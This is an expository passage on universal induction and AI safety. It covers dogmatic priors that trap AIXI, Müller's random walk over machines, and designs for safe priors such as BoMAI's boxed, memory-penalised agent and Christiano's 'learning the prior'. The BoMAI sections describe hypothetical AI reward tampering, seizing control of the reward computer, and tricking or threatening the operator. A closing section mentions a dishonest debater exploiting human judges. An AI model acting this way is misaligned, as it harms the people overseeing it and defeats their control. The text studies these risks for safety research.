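The designer can also keep AIXI fixed and change how it is scored. If AIXI's first action would be to pull the left lever, the designer can define an environment where the reward is always 0 after a left pull on the first move and always 1 otherwise, and give this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight in the score. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any policy that starts with another action scores at least 0.999. Other weights can bring the policy "do nothing" within any chosen margin of the top score.

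Pareto optimality, an older defence of AIXI, does not depend on the machine. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI meets this condition, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy does. To show that another policy is not superior to a given one, they take a history after which the two first act differently. They define an environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the given policy's next action is taken and 0 forever otherwise. The other policy does worse in this environment, so it is not superior.

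Leike concludes that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence because it depends on the choice of prior. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, still treat AIXI as the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence, but they accept that the choice of universal machine may cause problems in practice as well as in theory.

### What AIXI still learns

The convergence results for prediction carry over to AIXI, but only along the path it takes. As AIXI follows its policy, its estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value. In the lever example, it learns exactly what reward the left lever gives, but the result doesn't guarantee that it learns anything about the lever it doesn't pull. Convergence also limits the dogma, because if the left lever stopped giving any reward, AIXI would learn that too, and the threat would no longer deter it from trying the other lever.

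AIXI can explore too little even without a dogmatic prior. Leike reports a theorem by Laurent Orseau that applies to every Bayes-optimal agent of this type, whatever positive weights its prior uses. In some environment, the agent eventually settles on a strategy that seems good enough and stops exploring. If a better option opens up later, the agent never finds it, and from some step onward its value stays 1/2 below the best available. A well-chosen machine may make such failures less common but cannot rule them out.

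### Adding exploration

The most direct remedy is to make the agent explore more than AIXI would. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp starts exploring whenever the information it could gain exceeds a threshold that shrinks towards zero over time. With ε = 0.001, the expected gain from finding out whether the punishment is real is only about 0.011 bits, but the threshold eventually falls below that. If the agent's planning horizon does not grow too fast, its average shortfall from the best policy goes to zero on any universal machine.

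Thompson sampling is another such method. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. In the lever example, 999 draws in 1,000 produce a punishing environment, and the agent pulls left until the next draw. The agent needs at least 1,000 draws on average before it tries the right lever, but the first reward of 0.9 ends its dogmatic belief. Leike proves that the expected gap between Thompson sampling and the best policy shrinks to zero in every environment the agent considers.

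A more recent example is AIQI, the agent in Kim and Lee's *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026). AIQI predicts its own future reward directly, without a model of the environment, and takes a random action with a small fixed probability. Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, it performs as close to the best policy as desired in the long run, if its hypotheses include the true distribution of its own returns. That hypothesis needs only some positive weight, so a biased weighting can delay the result but not prevent it. They also cite a proof that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, can reliably get closer than 1/4 to the best value in every environment.

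Exploration is risky because some threats are real. Suppose that a third lever permanently ends all reward. An agent that picks one of the three levers uniformly at random one time in a hundred will pull this one about once in 300 steps. These guarantees do not count that as a failure, because they compare the agent with the best policy available from its current position, and every policy earns nothing once the agent is in the trap. Before anyone pulls the lever, a false threat and a true one can look exactly alike, so an agent that is certain to escape every dogma is also certain to test every real danger it can reach. Leike's general result is that an agent either falls into a trap or is not asymptotically optimal.

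### Short horizons and recoverable environments

Some restrictions on the task also weaken the effect of a dogmatic prior. Suppose that AIXI has to predict a sequence of bits and earns 1 for each correct prediction and 0 for each error. A dogmatic prior for a policy that gets only every third bit right holds AIXI to an average reward of 1/3, which is worse than tossing a coin. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI nevertheless succeeds at sequence prediction if it looks only one step ahead. When the policy is about to be wrong, AIXI learns to expect no reward for obeying it, so disobeying can't lower its expected reward. A single reward for a disobedient prediction then rules out the environment that punishes disobedience.

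Whether the remedy works depends on the task. The punishing environment withholds reward at the step where the agent disobeys as well as afterwards. In the lever example, an agent that looks one step ahead still expects a reward of 0.2 for obeying and at most 0.001 for disobeying, so it keeps pulling the left lever.

The problem can also be avoided in ergodic environments, which have a finite number of states and always let the agent get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Hutter proved that a Bayesian agent whose hypotheses are all ergodic environments eventually acts optimally if its planning horizon grows without limit, because full exploration then takes up a smaller and smaller share of that horizon.

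Leike shows that the growing horizon is essential. A common way to discount is to multiply the weight of each later reward by a constant such as 0.99, which puts about 99 per cent of the weight on the next 459 steps, however long the agent has been running. With a bounded horizon like this, a dogmatic prior can trap the agent even in ergodic environments, because a punishment need only outlast the horizon. The proof also requires that the agent's hypotheses all be ergodic environments. This requirement excludes permanent punishment from the prior, so a designer who relies on the proof has already made a strong choice about which worlds the agent can believe in.

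As a practical remedy, Genewein and colleagues suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor or agent on all of it. Records of other agents safely pulling right-hand levers would count against the hypothesis that such levers are disastrous for everyone, but not against the hypothesis that they are disastrous only for this agent. A designer can choose a language in which the second hypothesis is just as short as the first.

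## The view that some languages are more natural than others

The toy language Extended, which reverses the forecast about the emeralds, looks rigged because its one extra word serves only to make the wrong hypothesis short. Müller's U_bad looks rigged for the same reason. A defender of universal induction can reply that such machines are contrived and that a sensible person would choose a natural one. A neutral standard of naturalness would also limit deliberate bias, because anyone could measure how far a designer's machine departs from it. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* notes that Hutter has listed identifying "natural" Turing machines among the field's open problems.

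### Candidate standards

By one standard, a machine is more natural if its description is shorter. A machine with a handful of rules seems more natural than one that stores a million coin tosses. But the length of a description depends on the language it is written in, and each machine defines its own language. Müller measures how hard it is for one machine to emulate another by the length of the shortest compiler, a string that makes the first machine behave like the second. Every machine emulates itself with the empty string, so each machine is the simplest by its own measure, at zero bits.

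Another standard requires short compilers between machines in both directions. This admits dogmatic machines built around simple policies, and it sorts machines into families without identifying which family is natural. If U_bad has a hundred close relatives that can all imitate one another using short compilers, they meet the standard relative to one another, and the ordinary machine U_nice falls outside their family.

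A further proposal is to average over all machines, so that no single choice matters much:

P(s) = the sum of μ(U) × P_U(s) over all universal machines U,

where P_U(s) is the probability that U prints s, and μ(U) is the weight of U. The average is only as neutral as the weights. Müller tried to derive them from the lopsided cost of imitation between machines such as U_bad and U_nice: one bit in one direction and a million in the other.

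### Müller's random walk

Once a machine has read the first bit of its program, it behaves like some other machine for the rest of the input. A universal machine therefore becomes one machine after a 0 and another after a 1, and at least one of these successors must also be universal. Müller's random walk starts at any universal machine and moves to a universal successor at each step, choosing each with probability 1/2 if both are universal.

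From U_bad, a 0 leads to a machine that can only print s, the record of a million coin tosses. That machine is not universal, so the walk takes the 1 and arrives at U_nice. Returning to U_bad requires about a million particular bits in a row, which happens with probability around 2^−1,000,000. A long walk should therefore visit U_nice far more often than U_bad.

Müller hoped that the probability of finding the walk at each machine would settle to a fixed value, wherever the walk began. These values would form a stationary distribution, which one more step of the walk leaves unchanged:

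μ(U) = the sum of μ(V) × (the probability that V turns into U in one step) over all universal machines V.

The weights would follow from how the machines emulate one another, so nobody would have to choose them. The probability of a string would then be the total weight of the machines that print it when they receive no further input.

### Why the walk never settles

Müller proved that the set of all universal machines has no stationary distribution. His proof constructs a chain of machines M1, M2, M3 and so on. Machine Mi reads i bits. If they are all 0, it behaves like an ordinary universal machine from then on; otherwise it behaves like the next machine in the chain. Every machine in the chain is universal because a run of 0s leads to the ordinary machine. The machines all differ because Mi prints i − 1 ones when it receives no further input.

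The walk passes from M1 to M2 with probability 1/2, from M2 to M3 with probability 3/4, and from M3 to M4 with probability 7/8. At M10, the chance of leaving the chain is only 1 in 1,024. The probability of staying in the chain forever is

1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × … ≈ 0.289.

A walk that starts at M1 therefore has at least a 28.9 per cent chance of never returning. Since every universal machine can reach every other, a walk that starts at any other machine may also never return to it. In the long run, the probability of finding the walk at any particular machine falls to zero, so these probabilities cannot provide weights that add up to 1.

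Müller compares M1 to a computer virus, because each machine in the chain mostly emulates slightly altered copies of itself. These machines are not obviously natural, yet the walk can stay among them forever. How easily machines emulate one another therefore doesn't reliably show which of them are contrived.

### Renaming the outputs

Müller also gives a deeper reason for the failure. Let σ be a renaming, a computable rule that matches every string with exactly one string and leaves none out. The machine σ∘C runs C and then applies σ to the output. If C emulates D via x, then σ∘C emulates σ∘D via the same x. Renaming the outputs of every machine therefore leaves all compilers and all steps of the walk unchanged.

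Goodman's "grue" is a renaming of this kind. If we take Basic and swap green and blue in every record from day 10 onwards, the resulting language, Renamed, has the same programs with the same lengths.

| Program | Length | Record in Basic | Record in Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always green | 5 bits | green throughout | green through day 9, then blue |
| Switch from green to blue on day 10 | 12 bits | green through day 9, then blue | green throughout |

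The odds of 128 to 1 in favour of green emeralds become 128 to 1 against. If these are the only two hypotheses, the probability of a green stone on day 10 falls from 99.2 per cent to 0.8 per cent. Extended's extra word might make an inspector suspicious, but Renamed has no extra word, and the inspector could not tell it from Basic by grammar and program lengths alone. Neither language is universal, but the same swap works on the output of any universal machine.

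The symmetry that Goodman found between "green" and "grue" also holds between the machines U and σ∘U. Applying the swap σ twice restores the original, so the strings that let U emulate σ∘U are exactly the strings that let σ∘U emulate U. Emulation therefore requires strings of the same length in both directions, without the asymmetry that distinguished U_bad.

The swap can also be complex. Suppose that σ swaps the coin-toss string s with a string of a million 0s and leaves all other strings unchanged. One of the two machines then has a short program for the 0s and a long one for the coin tosses, and the other has the reverse. Each needs about a million bits to imitate the other, so we cannot tell from the compiler lengths which machine is the contrived one.

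Müller's second proof that the stationary distribution does not exist uses renaming. The set of all universal machines contains every renamed version of each of its members, so a stationary distribution would have to give each string the same probability as every string that a renaming can turn it into. Renamings can turn each string into infinitely many others, so every string would have to have probability zero.

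Müller illustrates the ambiguity with a box of gas. A physicist could record its state as a string that lists the particles' positions first and then their velocities, or the other way round. The two encodings differ by a computable renaming, but they can give the same state different complexities. Even the output of a Turing machine depends on a convention for reading its tape. He concludes that every attempt to remove the machine-dependent constants will face this ambiguity and must fail.

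His conclusion is convincing for any standard that depends only on how machines emulate one another. A standard could also use facts about what the strings stand for, such as how a sensor responds to light from the stones, but it would then build in assumptions about which features of the world matter. *Solomonoff induction* similarly says that arguments for a "most natural" machine "look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases". Such an argument may be good, but it has to draw on something other than the reliability that all universal priors share.

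Müller's later work avoids the choice of machine in another way. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, debate his theory of Algorithmic Idealism, in which universal induction determines the chances of an observer's next state. Müller restricts the theory to statistical claims that hold for every universal machine, provided the machine stays fixed as the data grow. Its predictions are also meant to hold after any computable re-encoding that preserves which strings extend which, such as the grue swap. The restriction allows claims about the long run but not a forecast about the stone found on day 10, because different machines give different forecasts.

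### Coin flips and Occam's razor

A universal prior is usually defined using programs generated by fair coin tosses, so a shorter program always has more weight than a longer one, whichever machine defines the prior. This appears to be the prior's one neutral feature, but Sterkenburg (2017) proves in *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability* that the definition does not need a fair coin.

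Suppose the coin lands on 1 nine times in ten. A program made of seven 1s then has a probability of about 0.478 and a program made of three 0s has a probability of 0.001, so the longer program is almost 480 times as probable. Yet universal machines produce exactly the same set of priors from this coin as from a fair one. The same is true of any computable source of random bits that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. The only other condition is that the source gives a positive probability to the code the universal machine uses to call up each other machine.

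An earlier theorem helps to explain why. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, showed that the priors of universal machines and the universal mixtures of hypotheses form the same class. To turn a mixture into a machine, they split the weight of each hypothesis into powers of two and assign one codeword to each part. A weight of 0.478 is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 plus smaller terms, so the hypothesis gets codewords of 2, 3, 4 and 5 bits and longer ones for the smaller terms. A machine that reads fair coin flips can therefore reproduce the weights that came from a biased coin. Sterkenburg's proof also adjusts the machines, because the biased coin affects the rest of the program as well as the codeword.

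This conversion changes the lengths of the programs but not the forecasts. Sterkenburg infers that the preference for short programs comes from one way of writing the prior down and is not a distinctive property of the prior. In his view, this undermines the link between universal induction and Occam's razor, so far as that link depends on the fair coin. It equally undermines the appeal to the principle of indifference, which would give programs of equal length equal probability because there is no reason to favour one over another.

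Sterkenburg also answers Hutter's proposal for a natural weighting. Hutter argued that weights of 2^−K(h) are optimal, essentially because no other permitted weighting exceeds them by more than a constant factor for any hypothesis. But every universal mixture includes the mixture with those weights as one of its hypotheses. Dividing that hypothesis's weight among all the others in proportion to 2^−K(h) changes no forecasts and gives each of them at least a fixed fraction of the weight Hutter recommended. Every universal prior is therefore optimal in the same sense, including the prior of U_bad.

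A defender of Occam's razor can correctly point out that each of these priors, U_bad as much as U_nice, favours strings with short programs on some machine. A prior can therefore favour simplicity in this sense and still contain whatever bias its designer wanted.

### Averages over machines

*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, an August 2026 preprint, examines averaging the priors of universal machines using a hyperprior, a set of weights over the machines. Its main theorem is that these averages form exactly the same class of priors as single machines do.

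Half of the proof is easy. Each machine's prior is a mixture of hypotheses, so an average of such priors is also a mixture of hypotheses, with the weights added up. For the other half, take any single prior ξ and any average c over all the machines. Since c is itself one of the hypotheses in ξ, one can remove a small part δ of the total weight from c and rescale the rest to get a new prior, ξ′. Then

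ξ = (1 − δ)ξ′ + δc,

because the last term puts back what was removed. The right-hand side is an average over machines, and it equals the single prior ξ.

Averaging therefore replaces the choice of a machine with the choice of a hyperprior. A hyperprior that gives half its weight to U_bad still gives the million coin tosses a probability above 1/4. The theorem holds even if the average includes machines that are not universal, which is convenient because no program can decide in general whether a machine is universal.

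According to the paper, any class of machines whose properties make it especially suitable for induction cannot allow arbitrary weights over all universal machines, since that would bring back every universal prior. A theory of natural machines therefore has to exclude some machines or restrict the weights, and give a reason for doing so.

Data can supply part of the reason. In the paper's scheme, a learner receives a set of separate documents and multiplies each machine's weight by the probability that machine gave to each document. The dominance bound still holds, so the learner's total loss exceeds that of the machine that generated the documents by at most −log2 of that machine's initial weight, however many documents there are. The updated average is again equivalent to the prior of a single machine, so training in effect replaces the learner's machine with one better suited to the data.

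"Natural" could then mean "suited to documents like these". But a machine that favours green and its grue counterpart are equally suited to documents about emeralds found before day 10.

### Judging machines from an agreed starting point

People who agree on a reference machine can still judge a designer's machine relative to it by estimating how many bits the reference machine needs to imitate the designer's. U_bad would need unusually many. The agreement is a convention, but it stops the designer from choosing both the machine and the standard for judging it. This bit count, the compiler length, can still fail to reveal a dogma about a simple policy, so an inspector would also have to compare what the two machines predict about actions the agent has not taken.

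Müller's walk also works on some restricted classes of machines. In his example, every machine in the class starts to behave like a chosen home machine whenever a chosen reset string u, at least two bits long, appears in the input. From any machine, the next |u| random bits spell out u with probability 2^−|u|, so the walk cannot stay in a chain of near-copies forever. The class is infinite, but the walk has a stationary distribution on it, in which the home machine has a probability of at least 2^−|u|, or at least 1/4 for a two-bit reset string.

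When such a distribution exists, compiler lengths limit how much the probabilities of two machines can differ. If C needs 10 bits to imitate D, and D needs 3 bits to imitate C, then D has between 1/1,024 and 8 times the probability of C. These limits are useful because the exact probabilities are generally uncomputable.

A restricted class can also cancel some of the preferences of individual machines. Suppose that, for every machine in the class, the class also includes one that renames the outputs by flipping every bit. If the class has a stationary distribution, that distribution gives 10111 and 01000 equal probability, even if particular machines favour one of them. But if the class includes renamed versions of its machines under renamings that can turn each string into infinitely many others, it has no stationary distribution, as with the set of all universal machines.

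The method also works on more than one class of machines. Applying the same renaming to every machine in a successful class produces another successful class, in which each renamed string has the original string's probability. With the grue swap, the second class gives the record "green through day 9, then blue" the same probability that the first class gives "green throughout".

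## The view that a prior can be designed to favour safe world models

A designer worried about one particular belief needs only a prior that counts against that belief and still lets the agent learn everything else, not a neutral universal machine. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, describe an agent whose prior penalises memory, so that the agent comes to treat the outside world as irrelevant to its reward. Paul Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano (2020), proposes in *Learning the prior* that people judge which descriptions of the world are plausible and that designers build the prior from those judgements.

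### An agent in a sealed room

An agent that maximises reward has a reason to take control of whatever delivers it. Cohen and colleagues argue that AIXI would eventually learn that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. If it found a way to seize that computer and keep people away, it would earn more reward by doing so than by performing any task its designers had in mind.

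Their alternative is Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), which runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types back text and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode lasts a fixed number of steps. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and every remaining step earns 0. BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise only the current episode's reward. By the time anything it has printed can affect the outside world, it has already received all of that reward.

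However, BoMAI has to learn where its reward comes from, and it acts on what it learns. The reward could be the number the operator types or the number stored in the computer's memory. Both hypotheses fit every observation as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. But under the second, BoMAI has a reason to trick the operator into starting a process in the outside world that eventually changes the memory. Since the data can't rule out either hypothesis, the prior determines which one BoMAI plans with.

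### A penalty on memory

Each of BoMAI's world models is a Turing machine that reads actions and outputs observations and rewards. It has two work tapes, one with ℓ cells and one unbounded. During an episode, the head on the unbounded tape cannot move, so the machine must compute on the ℓ cells. Between episodes, it can use the unbounded tape but cannot output anything. A model can therefore pause its simulation of the outside world during an episode and update it afterwards. But a model in which the current reward depends on outside events caused by the current actions must compute those events during the episode, on the ℓ-cell tape.

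The prior lowers a model's weight for each cell on that tape. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019), which describes an earlier version of the design, makes the weight proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of cells and β is between 0 and 1. Each extra cell multiplies the weight by β, a penalty of one bit if β is 1/2 and about ten bits if β is 1/1,000. The 2021 version also penalises the machine's internal states, because a machine could otherwise use them as hidden memory. Doubling the number of states lowers the weight as much as adding one cell.

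Suppose the model with a frozen outside world needs 100 cells and the model with tampering needs 103. The prior odds in favour of the frozen world are 8 to 1 if β is 1/2, and a billion to 1 if β is 1/1,000.

Memory use is harder to manipulate than program length. Adding one word to the language, as in Extended, can make any hypothesis short, but a model that has to store which of N situations it is in uses about log2 N bits of memory, whatever language the designer chooses. The forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* records the design's move towards penalising memory. Its first prior depended on the description length of the machine, and the argument relied on a "Natural Prior Assumption", later called the "No Grue Assumption". The memory penalty made that assumption obsolete, but the argument now relies on an assumption about memory.

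### Benign world models

A world model of this kind is a black box that turns actions into observations and rewards, so nobody can identify which part of it represents the outside world. Cohen and colleagues therefore define a safe model by comparing its output with real events. A model "models" a feature of the real world if, for every possible sequence of actions, its rewards have the same probability distribution as that feature's values would have in reality. They call a model benign if it models a feature that does not depend on outside events caused by actions in the same episode.

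"The number the operator types" is such a feature, because nothing BoMAI prints can reach the outside world and come back before the operator types it, but "the number in memory after the operator has gone home" is not. A model that matches no recognisable feature also fails the test. Cohen and colleagues say that making these definitions mathematically precise would be an enormous project, and they assume only that it is possible in principle.

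The definition concerns the agent's incentives and does not rule out other kinds of harm. An agent with a benign model has no reason to seek power outside the room, but a convincing wrong answer may earn it as much reward as a correct one. The authors consider this tolerable because people can discover the error and use what they learn to judge the next answer. BoMAI could also threaten the operator with some disaster outside. The authors reply that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can therefore prevent the disaster by doing nothing after leaving the room.

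BoMAI's prior also differs from Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior in whether the belief it favours is true, though neither prior changes the agent's aim. The dogmatic prior kept AIXI at the left lever with a false threat. BoMAI's prior favours the belief that outside events cannot change the current reward, which is true if the room and the computer work as intended.

### The theorem

Let µ be a perfectly accurate world model. A model is ε-accurate if, given the history so far and BoMAI's policy, the probability it assigns to any future event is within ε of the true probability. The Space Requirements Assumption is that, for small enough ε, every ε-accurate model that is not benign uses more memory than µ. The intuition is that any accurate model has to simulate the room, and a model in which outside events affect the reward has to simulate those events too.

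Given this assumption, Cohen and colleagues prove that

the probability that BoMAI, from some episode onwards, plans only with benign models → 1 as β → 0.

AIXI averages over all its hypotheses, but BoMAI plans each episode with the single most probable one. The proof shows that this model ends up accurate and small. Its accuracy follows from Hutter's earlier theorem that, if µ has positive prior weight, the predictions of the most probable model converge on the truth along the path the agent takes.

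The proof that the model is small starts by averaging all models that use more memory than µ, according to their weights, into one hypothesis, ρ. As β falls, the group's total weight becomes negligible compared with µ's. The data could still favour ρ, but only by luck, because µ generates the data. The chance that ρ keeps returning to a lead of at least c to 1 in the evidence, however long the agent runs, is at most 1/c. If µ starts with more than a million times the weight of the entire group, the chance that members of the group keep becoming the most probable model, however long the agent runs, is less than one in a million, because no member can outweigh µ unless the whole group does.

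After some episode, BoMAI's model is ε-accurate and, with probability close to 1, uses no more memory than µ. Under the assumption, an accurate model that is not benign would use more memory than µ, so the model must be benign.

BoMAI also needs a safe way to explore. In some episodes a human mentor chooses all the actions, and this is more likely when BoMAI expects to learn more from it. A mentor who knows about a trap can avoid it, unlike an agent that explores at random. The paper proves that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero.

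### Whether a harmful model could be the smaller one

The theorem depends on the assumption about memory, and the evidence for that assumption is thin. It comes from ten tasks on the leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated environments for testing agents. Among the neural-network agents that scored above the median on each task, the paper selects the one with the smallest network and measures its memory by the number of units in its widest hidden layer. A pendulum task with 3 state variables needed 8 units, a lunar landing task with 8 variables needed 64, and a walking task with 24 variables needed 400.

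Larger environments tended to need wider networks, but a harder version of the walking task, also with 24 variables, needed 1,600 units, so size was not the only influence. The agents also had to perform well in their environments, which is different from predicting everything that happens in them. The assumption, however, is about a room and the same room with an outside world added. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing environments where one strictly contains the other, and they do not claim to have settled the matter.

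Treating one thing as part of another does not guarantee that predicting it takes less memory. Suppose the operator asks for bridge designs and rewards those that will stand. If the operator is an excellent engineer, the reward matches an outside event, which is whether the bridge stands once somebody builds it. Simulating a bridge might well need fewer cells than simulating an engineer's mind. A model that predicts reward by simulating the bridge would not be benign, because it gives BoMAI a reason to influence what happens to the bridge after construction.

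One reply is that no engineer is always right, so a sufficiently accurate model has to capture the engineer's mistakes. Another is that the model also has to predict the text the operator types, which requires a detailed simulation of the operator. Once the model has that simulation, it needs little more to predict the reward, whereas a simulated bridge would be an extra component. These replies make the assumption plausible for an operator who writes a great deal. They are weaker if the operator types only a score that follows a simple rule about the outside world.

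The assumption may also be stronger than it needs to be. The model µ has to be right about every possible action, including those that BoMAI never takes, whereas an ε-accurate model only has to be right about the actions that BoMAI's policy selects. Suppose that µ uses 100 cells, 10 of them to predict the results of untried actions. A harmful model could drop those 10 and use 5 to model the outside world crudely. It would then use 95 cells, fewer than µ, which violates the assumption. But a benign model that dropped the same 10 cells and added nothing would use only 90, so the prior would favour it over both. In practice, it is enough for the smallest accurate model to be benign. If it is not, lowering β makes the problem worse, because a more severe penalty favours the smaller model more strongly.

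### The price of a severe penalty

Lowering β also slows learning. Suppose a false model uses 100 fewer cells than the true one, and each observation favours the true model by 0.326 bits on average, as in an earlier example. If β is 1/2, the false model starts 100 bits ahead, and the true model catches up after about 306 observations. If β is 1/1,000, the false model starts 997 bits ahead, and catching up takes about 3,050 observations.

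During that time, BoMAI may be planning with a small, inaccurate model. The Space Requirements Assumption covers only accurate models, so it does not rule out that this one is harmful. A smaller β therefore makes BoMAI more likely to settle permanently on benign models, but can also delay the episode at which it does so.

The demand on the mentor may grow as well. Cohen and colleagues prove that the squares of the probabilities of asking the mentor have an expected total of at most

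η × (entropy of the prior) / (w(mentor's policy) × w(µ)),

where η is a constant that sets how readily BoMAI explores, and entropy measures how uncertain it is at the start. If µ needs 100 cells, lowering β from 1/2 to 1/1,000 makes w(µ) so small that this limit rises by a factor of more than 10^200. The limit is only an upper bound, and BoMAI might need far less help than it allows. But it no longer assures anyone that the mentor's work will end within a reasonable time. Nor can the designer work out in advance how small β has to be, since that depends on the memory and weight of µ, which nobody knows.

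The theorem gives no time by which BoMAI's models become benign for good. For the period before that, the paper gives an informal argument. BoMAI should learn early on that opening the door ends its reward, and the mentor can repeat this lesson as often as necessary. It would probably learn this long before it knew enough about the outside world, which it never observes directly, to make elaborate plans there. This seems reasonable, but it is a guess about the order in which an agent learns things, and the prior does not enforce that order.

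No computer could run BoMAI as defined, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. Cohen and colleagues call it "wildly intractable" but hope it will guide practical designs. They compare it to minimax, an old method for searching through the moves of a game, which preceded the game-playing program AlphaZero. A practical version would have to replace the exact search over Turing machines with something like a trained network, and the network's inductive bias might not penalise memory in the same way.

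### Learning the prior from people

Christiano starts with a forecasting problem in which D is a large set of questions from the past few years, with their answers, and D\* is a set of questions about the coming years. The usual method is to train a neural network on D and apply it to D\*. Christiano objects that this relies on a "somewhat strange prior", which may favour the network with the smallest parameters or the one that training finds most easily. Neither resembles what a thoughtful person would believe after studying D. He also worries that indirect hypotheses, which predict the data by describing a reasoner who predicts them, can dominate an ordinary prior.

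If somebody could read all of D and then answer every question in D\*, the prior would be that person's own. D may contain billions of examples, however, so Christiano puts a written background model, Z, between the data and the person. It might contain a few methods for extrapolating trends, some assumptions about the world and estimates of important quantities. The best Z is the one that maximises

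log Prior(Z) + the sum of log P(y | x, Z) over all pairs (x, y) in D,

where x is a question and y its answer. *Notes on Learning the Prior* derives this from Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the answers are independent of one another once Z is fixed.

People supply both terms. For the first, they read Z and judge how plausible it is. For the second, they assume Z is true and estimate the probability of answer y to question x. They need to consider only one question at a time. They cannot do this for billions of questions and every candidate Z, so one network learns to imitate their judgements of Z and another, f, learns to imitate their forecasts. The next step is to search for the Z with the highest total, while f keeps training on the current Z. After the search, people use the selected Z to answer a random sample of D\*, and a network learns from those answers how to answer the rest.

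In a comment, Christiano compares the human judges to the programming language of a universal prior, and Z to the program. Choosing the judges therefore replaces choosing the language. The procedure does not solve Goodman's riddle, because it relies on judges who already think "green" is a better word than "grue" and does not show why it is.

### Huskies on snow

Beth Barnes, in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, explains the proposal with photographs of dogs. The labellers know what dogs are but cannot name all the breeds. In D, every husky stands on snow. In D\*, some stand on grass. One background model describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog rather like a wolf. Another labels any photograph "husky" if it has many white pixels in its lower half. Both fit D equally well. Almost any person would prefer the first, but an ordinary network may well learn the second.

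Some invented numbers show how the objective works in this case. Suppose D contains 100 photographs of huskies, and people who rely on either description give the correct label a probability of 0.9 for each photograph. They judge that the description of the dog has a prior probability of 1 in 100 and the rule about white pixels has one of 1 in 100,000. The last column shows the result if the pixel rule is slightly easier to apply, so that people who use it give the correct label a probability of 0.97.

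| | Wolf-like dog | White pixels | White pixels, easier to apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| log2 Prior(Z) | −6.6 | −16.6 | −16.6 |
| Sum of log2 P(y given x and Z) | −15.2 | −15.2 | −4.4 |
| Total | −21.8 | −31.8 | −21.0 |

When the two descriptions fit equally well, human judgement decides, and the description of the dog wins by 10 bits, or about 1,000 to 1. People who have read it will recognise a husky on grass, and the last network learns to do the same. In the final column, the rule about pixels wins even though people still find it a thousand times less plausible, because it fits better by 0.11 bits per photograph, or about 11 bits over 100 photographs. The human prior gives a fixed advantage, so a misleading cue that predicts slightly better throughout D will eventually overcome it.

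### When nobody can read Z

A few pages of notes cannot hold everything a large network would learn from D. Christiano accepts that the notes would have to hold roughly as much as the network's weights for the method to compete with ordinary training. He names two techniques that might let people work with a Z of that size. In amplification, a person answers a hard question with the help of trained models that handle parts of it. In debate, two models argue about what follows from Z, quoting short passages, and a person judges the argument. Z could then be as large as a library, or exist only as the output of another network that produces any passage on request.

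He later became less optimistic about this. In a comment on the post, he writes that he has moved away from the idea of a Z much larger than a network and now expects Z to reflect the structure of the ordinary network. Barnes considers a version of this in which Z is a neural network with notes attached, such as "neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". People who trust the notes can run the network and use what it detects.

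The notes could be false. Someone could label the part that detects snow as the part that detects huskies, and Z would fit D as well as before. Only the prior can penalise the false label, so people have to examine the structure. If the supposed husky detector responds only to snow, and not to the ears, tail or coat, they can reject the label. Barnes says this resembles microscope AI, in which researchers study what a trained network has learned and use that knowledge without deploying the network. Both approaches depend on people understanding such a network well enough to use everything it has learned, and Barnes leaves open whether they can.

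Forecasting with a large Z may be manageable, because any single question involves only a small part of it. Judging Prior(Z) is harder, because it is the probability that all of Z is true. If Z consists of 1,000 independent statements, each 99 per cent likely to be true, the probability that all of them are true is about 1 in 23,000. A single false statement reduces that probability to zero. Prior(Z) therefore tends to fall as Z gets longer, which reintroduces a preference for short descriptions even if nobody counts the words.

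In practice the statements would depend on one another, and people can think about only a few at once. Knowing the probabilities of small groups is not enough, in general, to work out the probability of the whole set. *Notes on Learning the Prior* shows this with a four-sided die. The statements "the result is 1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "1 or 4" are each true with probability 1/2. Any two are both true with probability 1/4, and all three are true together with probability 1/4. Replacing the last statement with "2 or 3" leaves the probabilities for single statements and pairs unchanged, but all three can no longer be true together. A judge who saw only pairs could not tell the two sets apart, and a dishonest debater could exploit this.

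The *Notes* also report an objection from Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate. A network that generates the statements of Z could move in tiny steps from a sentence about huskies to one about ripe tomatoes. Neighbouring sentences would mean nearly the same thing, but the first and last would be unrelated, with no clear boundary between them. Nobody could then divide Z into small independent groups to judge separately. Irving and others still think it is worth studying when such shortcuts fail, because a judge who knew this could leave a margin for error.

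### Networks with aims of their own

The method still uses neural networks, so their strange prior seems to return at the last step. Christiano replies that every network in his scheme answers questions drawn from the same pool as its training examples. People decide how what is learned from D applies to D\*, and the networks only fill in the gaps between human answers. That limits how much a network's inductive bias can matter on average, though two different networks would still differ on some answers. Christiano told a reader that image classifiers trained this way would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images altered to cause mistakes.

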